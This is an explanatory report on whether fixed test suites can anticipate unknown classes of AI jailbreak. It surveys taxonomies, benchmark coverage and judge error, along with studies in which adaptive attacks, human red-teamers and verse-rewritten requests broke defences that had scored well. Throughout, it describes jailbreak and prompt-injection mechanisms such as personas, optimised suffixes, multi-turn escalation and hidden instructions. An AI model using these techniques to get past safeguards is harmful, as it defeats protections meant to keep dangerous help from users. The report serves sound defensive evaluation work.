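# Can fixed test frameworks anticipate unknown classes of AI jailbreak?

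## What is a jailbreak, and when does one count as a new class?

A jailbreak is a user input that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A capable model can give effective help with malicious software or dangerous pathogens, so developers build in safeguards against such requests. Users have looked for ways around these safeguards since chatbots became widely used in late 2022.

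Developers and government institutes test these safeguards before a model's release. Much of that testing uses known attacks, but attackers also use others. Whether such tests can anticipate new kinds of attack depends partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as a new kind.

### The safeguards around a model

Developers protect a model with several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the preparations for releasing the GPT-6 Astra model, lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. Anthropic describes much the same arrangement for its Claude Fable 5 model, with the addition of access controls.

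After a model has learned from general text, its developer trains it further to decline forbidden requests. The model then tends to refuse such requests, but it has no list of banned topics to check them against. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes two ways in which this tendency fails. A request can take a form that the safety training never covered but that the model still understands, such as an unusual encoding. A request can also make the safety training conflict with another training goal, such as following instructions.

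A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads requests, answers or the main model's internal signals and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The developer decides how cautious to make it. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around dangerous requests, where the classifier also blocks content that is probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for its earlier models.

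Account monitoring is slower. The developer reviews past use for signs of abuse and can then restrict or close an account. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. An attacker who gets past the model and the classifier may still lose the account, but only after receiving the answer.

When a model has several layers of safeguards, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

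### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker, although the two often appear together. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model work against its user's purpose. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page about kettles that contains an invisible line telling the assistant to praise one brand.

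Sources define jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. NIST calls the hidden kind of prompt injection "indirect" and also recognizes a "direct" kind, in which the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (January 2024), the programmer Simon Willison complained that an earlier edition of NIST's report wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) separates the two more clearly. It defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, which is to defeat the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, which is to override instructions the model should trust. For example, getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks no safety rule. The same trick can serve both purposes, so research on one is often useful for the other, but a good score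 against injections doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks.

### Prompt, variant, class

Take a harmless case. A publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and has trained it never to give away an ending.

- **A single prompt.** One reader asks the bot to play a gossiping librarian who tells everyone how the books end, and it works. The publisher can block that exact message.
- **A variant of a known technique.** Another reader swaps the librarian for a retired policeman, or writes in French. The words are new and the trick is the same: the bot answers in character, and the character has no rule about endings.
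- **A new class.** A third reader invents no character and never asks for the ending. This reader asks a string of innocent questions about who was where in each chapter, and works out the culprit from the answers. No single message contains the forbidden request, so training the bot to resist role-play does nothing.

An attack class is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism. Variants of an attack are easy to produce in huge numbers, so a test can contain a great many attacks that use very few mechanisms. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research group FAR.AI using 67 basic techniques, which they call primitives. They call a combination of primitives a composite, and a composite with every detail filled in a variant. Even with restrictions on which combinations were allowed, the 67 primitives could produce more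 than 100 million variants.

Composite attacks are hard to classify as either variants or new classes. On the two models that proved susceptible, Timm and colleagues compared combinations chosen by experts with combinations drawn at random. The experts' combinations succeeded more often, but both sets had similar patterns of success across ten pairings of model and subject area, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers concluded that expert selection made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The sample is small, but the result suggests treating most new combinations as strong variants.

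Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it gets past the safeguards very broadly, and non-universal, or narrow, if it extracts some information in specific circumstances. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if more than 75% of attempts succeed in at least one of five areas of misuse. Either kind may use an old mechanism or a new one.

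Five mechanisms come up again and again in accounts of how jailbreaks have developed:

- **2022, role-play personas:** the user gives the model a character to play who has no restrictions.
- **2023, optimised suffixes:** a search program finds a string, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes a refusal less likely.
- **2024, long-context examples:** the user fills a very long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies.
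- **2024, multi-turn escalation:** the conversation starts innocently and moves towards the forbidden subject by small steps.
- **2025, verse:** the user puts the request in the form of a poem.

### Where one class ends and the next begins

Whether that list contains five classes depends on the classification scheme. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort jailbreaks into seven types by their dominant mechanism. *BELLS-O* (2026), a study of the systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, uses three categories. Damianakis and Psounis built six classes for injections, though several of the techniques in them began as jailbreaks. Two entries from the list show how much the schemes differ.

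| Scheme | Main groups | Optimised suffixes | Multi-turn escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 3 | A group of their own, with other optimised attacks | Described alongside automated attacks |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 | With other attacks that exploit the model's internal or diagnostic signals | A group of its own |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 6 | Usually under obfuscation | Under social engineering |
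| *BELLS-O* | 3 | Under obfuscation | Absent |

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families and puts automatically optimised attacks outside all of them, because it treats automation as a separate dimension. This has some merit, since knowing that a computer found an attack doesn't explain why the attack works.

Damianakis and Psounis are unusual in stating when they would add a class. The attack must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must not be describable as a technique within an existing class. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, and a distinct kind of defence must apply to it. Under these rules, they add none of the usual candidates. They treat multi-turn escalation as an old persuasion technique, commitment, spread over several messages, and long-context examples as faked conversation.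 They see an optimised suffix as the product of a search method and classify it by what the string looks like. By the same reasoning, verse would count as rewording, a form of obfuscation. The five entries on the dated list would then fall into four classes that the scheme already has.

The two researchers also checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. They drew up the six classes in 2026, with all these attacks in view, so the fit does not show that anybody could have drawn them up in 2022. They call the number six a heuristic and the scheme's coverage a hypothesis open to refutation. Under the three-source rule, a mechanism that one attacker has used once cannot yet be a class, however dangerous it is.

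Splitting classes finely, by contrast, will produce new ones all the time and make any fixed list look out of date. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack benchmarks, found that sixty of the lowest-level categories in its own taxonomy each held ten or more distinct techniques. One of them, named after the best-known method for optimising suffixes, held 67 attacks, and the audit suggests dividing it into four.

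How finely classes are defined changes a test's coverage, which is the share of a stated set of attack classes that the test contains. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presents a test from an industry and academic consortium. Its taxonomy divides eight categories into seventeen finer mechanisms. The test implements twelve attacks, with at least one in every category, and the taxonomy assigns each attack to exactly one mechanism. If a class means a category, coverage is 100%. If it means a mechanism, coverage is at most 12 out of 17, or about 71%. The taxonomy covers only attacks that fit in a single message, so neither the eight categories nor the seventeen mechanisms include multi-turn escalation.

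Damianakis and Psounis's condition about defences is probably the most useful one for judging safeguards. If the defences that stop known attacks also stop a new one, it is a variant for practical purposes; otherwise the test missed something, whatever the attack is called. The drawback is that the classification then depends on the defence. An attack written in verse could be a variant for a developer whose classifier reads the model's answers, but a new class for one who relies on trained refusals.

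### Kinds of test, and what a success rate measures

A fixed assessment framework is a test whose attacks, scoring rules and categories are set before anyone tests the model. Fixing these makes results comparable between models and over time. The MLCommons benchmark is one example, and MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them.

A static test replays attacks written without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. Timm and colleagues count an attack as static even if an AI model has rewritten it, provided the rewriting didn't take the target's responses into account. Their leaderboard excludes attacks that search against a live target, and they say that meeting its standard does not guarantee a model is secure.

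Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or a regulator to find its weaknesses, and it is usually adaptive. Developers tend to use static tests as well. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also set its newest automated attackers on the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, lists red-teaming and static evaluations as separate types of evidence in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It adds that developers should reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks develop after release.

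Most of these tests report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a tester applies 10 techniques to each of 20 forbidden requests, and 14 of the 200 attempts succeed. The rate is 7%. But if all 14 successes came from one technique, that technique's rate is 14/20, or 70%, and an attacker who knows to use it would succeed about 70% of the time. The overall rate also excludes any class the tester left out, so it would be 7% whether the model resisted that class perfectly or not at all.

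The rate also depends on how the judge, human or automated, defines success. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates that attacks' inventors had published, partly, they say, because studies use different definitions. Some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt at the task, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% and 41% would be attack success rates only if the judge counted every non-refusal as a success and the other layers of protection were switched off.

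### Three meanings of "anticipate"

In the strictest sense, anticipating a class means naming it before it appears. The publisher in the earlier example would have had to write down, before any reader tried it, that someone might piece the ending together from innocent questions. To show that a class was anticipated in this sense, we need a dated prediction that was specific enough to be wrong, followed by the attack it described.

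A second meaning is estimating how much is still unseen. The publisher might not know what the next trick will be, but could still judge that several remain from how often readers report new ones. Such an estimate could help a regulator decide how far to trust a list, but it would not help anyone block a particular attack. It also requires a settled definition of a class, because no one can estimate how many classes are missing without knowing what counts as one.

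The third kind of anticipation is withstanding a class without having named it. The publisher could add a program that reads every answer and blocks any that identifies the culprit, whatever the reader did to get it. That would stop the librarian, the policeman and many tricks not yet invented, but not the reader with the innocent questions, because no single answer in that conversation names anyone. To measure this, a tester has to attack the defence with classes its designers had not seen, so a test built only from attacks they already knew cannot measure it.

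## What do the standard tests contain, and what do they leave out?

A standard jailbreak test, also called a benchmark or suite, has four parts: a list of forbidden tasks, a list of attack methods, a judge and a scoring rule. The tester applies the attack methods to the tasks and sends the resulting prompts to the model. The judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or not, and the scoring rule turns the labels into a number or a grade.

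### Three suites

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, has 510 forbidden tasks and 18 attack methods. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, the benchmark audit by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorts the methods by how they work. About half are search programs that optimise the input until the model stops refusing. Five use persuasive or deceptive prompts, some refined by a second language model and some written by hand. Three use plain language, including one that makes the request directly. The rest are for models that read images.

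JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 tasks. It uses a collection of hand-written jailbreaks, one method in which a language model refines the prompt, and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known method for finding suffixes.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft, version 0.5, of MLCommons' AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark starts from 1,200 requests in twelve hazard categories and rewrites each one with at least 19 attack tactics, so each model receives at least 22,800 prompts. Some tactics put the request in a template, such as a fictional scenario, and others disguise its wording with an encoding.

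| Suite | Forbidden tasks | Attack methods | Optimised suffixes | Multi-turn escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | 18 | Yes | No |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | GCG, one refinement method, hand-written prompts | Yes | No |
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 | 1,200 | At least 19 | No | No |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench include role-play personas and optimised suffixes, the two oldest of the five mechanisms listed earlier. Neither includes long-context examples, multi-turn escalation or verse.

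MLCommons has issued two further versions. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out version 0.7, which has a new taxonomy but no scores. Version 1.0, with its twelve attacks and seventeen mechanisms, followed later in 2026. Version 0.7 deliberately leaves out multi-turn attacks because they depend on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who reacts to it, which makes them hard to label and to repeat under controlled conditions. It also leaves out prompts that combine several techniques when no single one dominates. Both exclusions make sense for a test that must give repeatable results, but they mean that its attacks are chosen partly for repeatability, which a real attacker doesn't need.

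Some newer tests cover a wider range of attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes multi-turn jailbreaks, takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions and keeps its test items private. Its score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent, which they probably are not, about fifty attempts at 1.4% would give an even chance of at least one success.

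FAR.AI's leaderboard, which has a catalogue of 67 basic techniques, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines four public evaluations with a new test of "common adversarial techniques", which are by definition already known.

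### From labels to a grade

Version 0.5 of AILuminate Jailbreak scores a model twice with the same judge, once on the plain requests and once on the attacked versions. Each score is the percentage of answers that the judge considers harmless. The difference between them is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = score on plain requests − score under attack

MLCommons then converts each score into one of five grades. A model is Excellent if no more than 0.1% of its answers are harmful. The other four grades compare the model with a reference system. It is Very Good if it gives less than half as many harmful answers as the reference, Good if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, Fair if it gives up to three times as many, and Poor beyond that.

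Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models with openly downloadable weights and reported the results without naming the models. The average score fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. Thirty-five models dropped at least one grade, and six of those dropped two. No model was graded above Good under attack.

The score gives every tactic the same weight, even though two tactics lowered scores a great deal and the weakest had almost no effect. A tester could therefore raise every model's score by adding tactics that do not work. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics dampen the result and that it depends "critically on the choice of tactics". They also say that the grade is not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

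### When the judge is wrong

To choose a judge for version 0.5, Goel and colleagues tested five candidates on 921 labelled items, which they had put through all the attack techniques. The one they chose wrongly passed 17.1% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones.

These errors do not cancel out. Let *v* be the share of a model's answers that really are harmful. The judge flags 82.9% of those answers and 29.7% of the others, so the harmful share that it reports is:

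0.829*v* + 0.297(1 − *v*) = 0.297 + 0.532*v*

A flawless model (*v* = 0) would therefore score 70.3%, and a model that always gave harmful answers would score 17.1%. Differences between models shrink by almost half. A model that fails 1% of the time would score 69.8% and one that fails 5% of the time would score 67.6%, although the second fails five times as often. The best-defended models are in this range, so the judge is least useful for the most important comparisons.

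The same formula shows how much depends on the choice of judge. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are in fact harmless. The five candidates would give it these scores:

| Candidate | Harmful answers passed | Harmless answers flagged | Score (true value 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 60% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 22% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 77% |
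| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 73% |

Candidate 4 comes close to the true value only because its two kinds of error happen to balance at that point. Goel and colleagues preferred a judge that misses few harmful answers, which is reasonable for a safety test, and they rely on comparison with a reference system to offset some of the noise.

Comparing models with a reference system cannot correct for all of the judge's errors. To be graded Very Good under attack, a model must give harmful answers at less than half the reference system's rate. The judge would wrongly flag 29.7% of a flawless model's answers, so that model could get the grade only if the reference system's rate were above 59%. The average rate for all 39 models under attack was 40%. None of them scored above Good, which may be due as much to the judge's errors as to the models.

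The Resilience Gap has a similar problem. With these error rates, no model can score above 70.3%, yet the average score on plain requests was 79.9%. If the labelled sample is representative, the judge must flag harmless answers less often when the request is plain than when it is disguised. Even a model that behaved perfectly in both conditions would then show a gap of about ten points or more, half the benchmark's average gap.

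MLCommons says that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Judge error is also why version 0.7 came without scores, and MLCommons (2026) announced it with the words "This is not a Benchmark release". MLCommons had no breakdown of the judge's reliability by type of attack, and overall accuracy can be high even if the judge consistently gets one type wrong.

A new attack class makes this worse, because nobody has measured the judge's error rate on it. If the attack leads a model to answer in an unfamiliar code, for instance, the judge may not recognise the answer as harmful, and the test would then record a successful attack as a safe answer.

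### An audit of the attack literature

Identifying what the suites leave out requires a list of the attacks they could have included. The Palo Alto Networks researchers tried to compile one for attacks on a deployed model, excluding attacks on its training. They used a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to extract every named attack from 932 papers, dated from the start of 2023 to April 2026, in a public database of research on language-model security. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,521 attack groups, which they arranged in a taxonomy of 507 categories.

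A large part of the work was merging different names for the same attack. GCG appeared under 29 names across 376 papers, and another method, AutoDAN, had 11. Counting names without merging them would greatly overestimate how many kinds of attack exist.

The researchers then placed the 507 categories in a matrix. The four rows are the attacker's targets: getting past the safety training, hijacking the system's tools, extracting private information, and disrupting the service. The six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. Instructional attacks, for example, exploit the way a model ranks competing instructions, and cross-modal attacks exploit safety measures that work for text but not for images or sound.

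They mapped three main suites onto the matrix: HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection against agents, which are models that can use tools. The table gives the number of categories in each cell and marks the cells that at least one suite tests.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
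| Safety bypass | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
| Tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The suites test at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) if partly tested cells are excluded. Adding JailbreakBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT covers no further cells. The two agent suites, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test the same two cells, although the researchers say that the three main suites do not overlap. HarmBench shares no cells with either agent suite.

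The sorting seems reliable enough for a table this coarse. Human reviewers agreed with the language model on 92% of a sample of 200 classifications, and two experts working separately chose the same cell for 86% of another sample.

### A quarter, four-fifths or a twentieth

The 25% figure is less informative about jailbreaks than it seems, because only the top row concerns getting a model to produce forbidden content. In that row, the suites at least partly test four of the six cells. The bottom row covers attacks that make a model slow or expensive to run. One of them makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) while their answers stay correct. This threatens the company paying for the computing, but HarmBench was not designed to measure it.

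Weighting the cells by the number of categories in them gives a very different result. The six tested cells contain:

78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 categories

That is 409 out of 507, or about 81%. In the safety-bypass row it is 364 out of 377, or 97%. The researchers report the overall figure as roughly 80% but argue against using it, because a cell may have few categories when few people have studied it, rather than because it poses little danger. They point to an attack in the model-internals column that succeeded 96% of the time on tasks where GCG succeeded 69% of the time. It works by suppressing refusal words while the model generates its answer, which takes more control than a chat window gives. Its omission is serious for a developer who publishes a model's weights but matters much less for one who offers only a chat service.

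A stronger reason to distrust the 80% figure is that it counts every category in a cell as covered if the suite tests that cell at all. The obfuscation cell has 125 categories, and HarmBench's methods there are nearly all searches for adversarial strings or similar disturbances of the input. JailbreakBench is marked as fully testing the same cell based on GCG alone. The researchers matched each of HarmBench's 18 methods to one category, so HarmBench can directly match at most 18 of the 377 categories in the safety-bypass row, or just under 5%. That figure may be too low, since a method that uses a language model to refine prompts can produce several kinds of attack, but it is probably closer than 80% to what most people mean by coverage.

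Another scheme would change the figures again. *Guarding the Guardrails*, for instance, has separate families for cognitive overload and goal conflict, but the matrix has no column for either.

All of these percentages are shares of a list of known attacks. An undiscovered class is missing from both the suite and the list, so it doesn't affect the result. Suppose a suite tests 8 of the 10 classes on a list, which gives it 80% coverage. If five more classes exist that nobody has discovered, the suite really covers 8 of 15, or 53%, but no one can calculate that until the five are discovered. A 2022 suite of role-play personas could have had full coverage of the classes known at the time, and it would have lost that coverage in 2023 even though the suite hadn't changed.

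### Does a fifth of new attacks extend the taxonomy?

The Palo Alto Networks researchers also report a novelty rate of about 18%, but this figure does not measure the share of new attacks that known categories miss. The researchers take it to mean that roughly one-fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy".

The rate is the number of times a paper presented an attack as its authors' own invention (1,173) divided by all mentions of attacks (6,366), including every repeat mention of an old attack. The researchers corrected some false claims of invention but otherwise accepted what the papers claimed. On average, a paper mentioned 7.4 attacks and presented 1.4 of them as its authors' own. If papers had mentioned twice as many old attacks, the rate would have fallen by nearly half, even if authors had invented just as many new ones.

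The rate fell from 27% in the second half of 2023 to 15% a year later, and was back up to 20% in the first half of 2026. The number of claimed inventions per paper changed less, falling from 1.6 to 1.2 and then rising to 1.4. Neither series is evidence that researchers are running out of attacks to publish, though a new attack may not belong to a new class.

The direct way to test whether attacks extend the taxonomy is to check whether they fit its categories. There were 161 groups that fitted none, and 41 of these contained attacks that papers had claimed as new. The researchers reviewed them and found that most were umbrella terms, attacks on training, or not attacks at all. About eight were borderline, and none needed a new category. By this measure, almost no attacks extend the taxonomy.

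But that isn't good evidence that the classes are complete, because the researchers, like Damianakis and Psounis, already knew the attacks when they drew up their scheme. The language model that extracted the attacks also tended to miss unfamiliar ones. In a check of 13 papers, it found 76 of the 85 attacks that a human expert counted, and all nine that it missed were lesser-known. An attack that works in a new way is likely to be obscure at first, so it is the kind this method would be most likely to miss.

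### Categories without attacks

Of the 507 categories, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers wrote the other 106 themselves, drawing on other security literature and reasoning about what an attacker might try. Examples include instructions hidden in sound files and calendar invitations.

MLCommons takes the opposite approach. In version 0.7, Maple and colleagues require every category to be backed by at least one real attack, and they consider the taxonomy complete once every attack they have collected fits into it. This keeps out speculation, but it also prevents them from listing a type of attack that no one has yet carried out.

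The 106 categories show that a taxonomy can help testers identify attacks that its sources do not describe. If people have hidden instructions in web pages and images, a tester can easily think of calendar invitations and check those too. But the additions combine delivery routes, targets and techniques that the scheme already recognises. This reasoning fills in cells of the matrix and would not have produced a seventh column. The researchers do not separate the categories they found in other literature from those they reasoned out, so it is unclear how many of the 106 were new ideas even in this limited sense. They also did not test whether the attacks work.

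The five empty cells in the matrix are a small test of the same idea. The researchers consider three of them to be coherent kinds of attack that their papers happen to lack, and say that the other two would require an attacker to defeat two defences at once. One of the three is information theft by indirect injection. InjecAgent and AgentDojo already test it, InjecAgent with 32 data-stealing attacks in 17 user scenarios each. Another is service disruption through images or sound, and the researchers note that their papers do contain such attacks, which they had filed in neighbouring cells. Safety bypass by indirect injection, one of the two cells that involve defeating two defences, has also been demonstrated. These three blanks correspond to attacks that work, which supports the reasoning behind the matrix, but in each case somebody had found the attack before the matrix pointed to it.

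## What happens to a good score when the attacks change?

A test suite could include every known class of attack and still give a misleading score, because it holds only a few examples of each class. A model may resist those examples and fail against others that work the same way. To measure how much the score changes, researchers retest a defence that did well against fixed attacks, using different ones.

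Most of these experiments concern prompt injection against agents, which is easier to score than jailbreaking. AgentDojo, one of the agent suites in the Palo Alto Networks audit, gives an agent a user's task, such as checking a calendar, and hides an attacker's instruction in the material the agent reads. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, for example by looking for an email the agent sent. No language model judges whether an answer was harmful, so these results avoid the judge errors that distort jailbreak scores.

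### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) against jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of the new attacks |
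|---|---|---|
| Adds text to the prompt that reminds the model of its task or its rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90–94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON, over 80% for Data Sentinel |

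The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table does not rank them.

In every attack, the attacker proposed candidate prompts, ran them against the defended system, scored the results and used the best prompts to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker: the suffix-finding method GCG, a language model that learned from its scores, a search program in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, and people. For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most likely to break it. The search program could also see signals such as how confident a detector was that a text was malicious.

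MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. The search program raised the success rate to 96%.

AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence, but the search program broke it in 75% of scenarios. When Nasr and colleagues added one defence at a time, the fixed attack still never succeeded, while the search program's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%, so the fixed test could not distinguish the best defence from the worst.

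As a group, people did better than the search program. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch what the agent did but did not know whether a defence was present. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the entrants and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since many of them attempted each scenario and the program had only one run. Only three entrants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

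### Known tricks, fitted to the target

Breaking these defences did not require a new class of attack. Nasr and colleagues say that existing ideas were enough once they had adapted them to each defence. The search program tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, and the researchers noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet. A suite could therefore cover every mechanism that broke these defences and still report attack success rates near zero.

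The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models for the US Commerce Department, got a similar result when it tested a single model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, describes the test. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version.

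Working with UK AISI, they then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They wrote the attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and measured success on tasks they had set aside. The strongest original attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Because they had not used the test tasks to develop the attacks, they could not have got this result by fitting the attacks to those tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

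Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so the 81% figure doesn't show how current models would perform. But a tester with only the fixed attacks would have correctly reported that the new version was an improvement and seen no sign of the weakness the red team found.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many defences fail against new attacks because they learn to recognise text that looks like a known injection, so an attacker can keep the goal and change the wording. To address this, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on attacks generated by an adaptive attacker. The automated attacker found two templates that worked and mostly repeated them, so the model saw many attacks but little variety. After training, the success rate of one family of attacks left out of the training data rose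 from 25.7% to 30.7%.

He and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, but their averages show that the training gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Fixed attacks left out of training succeeded 19.6% of the time with the training and 33.3% without it. A new adaptive search still succeeded 40.0% of the time with the training, compared with 57.5% without it.

### Harmful requests in verse

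A score can also collapse when the attack isn't adapted to the target model. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn each of the 1,200 plain requests from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark into a poem. They used the same instruction every time, which told it to preserve what the request asked for and not to make it more harmful. They then sent both versions of each request once to each of 25 models from nine providers. Three language models judged the roughly 60,000 answers by majority vote.

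The share of harmful responses rose from 8.1% for the plain requests to 43.1% for the poems. The researchers wrote another 20 poems by hand, and these succeeded 62% of the time.

| Provider | Plain requests | Poems | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 57 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 56 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 49 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 46 |
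| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3 |

Results on plain requests did not reliably predict results on poems. Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to similar shares of the plain requests, 2.9% and 2.3%, but to 55.4% and 0.6% of the poems. xAI's models had the second-worst rate on plain requests and the third-best on poems. OpenAI's rate was low on plain requests but rose about fivefold on poems.

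Some of the rise may come from the judging. The three judges were among the 25 models tested, and they counted any answer that went along with a harmful request as unsafe, whether or not it was useful. Human annotators checked 600 answers and largely agreed with the judges. If the judges were more likely to flag answers to poems than answers to prose, the study overstates the effect, but this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also used only one model and one instruction to write the 1,200 poems, and other ways of writing them might give different rates.

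Bisconti and colleagues say that putting prompts in verse raised the share of harmful responses by more than MLCommons' own jailbreak techniques did. Those techniques raised it by about 20 percentage points in the draft AILuminate Jailbreak results. The comparison is weak because MLCommons tested different models and used a different, error-prone judge.

Bisconti and colleagues place verse in a known family of attacks, stylistic obfuscation, and a paper by Nasr and colleagues had listed poems a month earlier among the formats that their search program tried. Still, verse comes closer to a new class than anything in the experiments on adapted attacks, because it changes the whole form of the request.

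Later research also suggests that verse is one member of a larger class of attacks, so adding poems to a test suite would cover only part of that class. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), researchers removed poetic devices one at a time and found that no single device was necessary or sufficient for the effect. They attribute it to accumulated irregularities in the format. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up by the group behind the verse study, reports on 40 harmful requests framed as stories. The group suggests that the stories add fictional framing to the same shift in style, which would make them a composite attack rather than a separate kind of failure.

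The practical criterion suggested earlier was whether existing defences stop the attack. By that criterion, whether verse is a new class or a variant depends on the developer. It was mostly a variant for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose existing safeguards stopped most of it, but it worked like a new class against DeepSeek and Google.

### How large is the gap?

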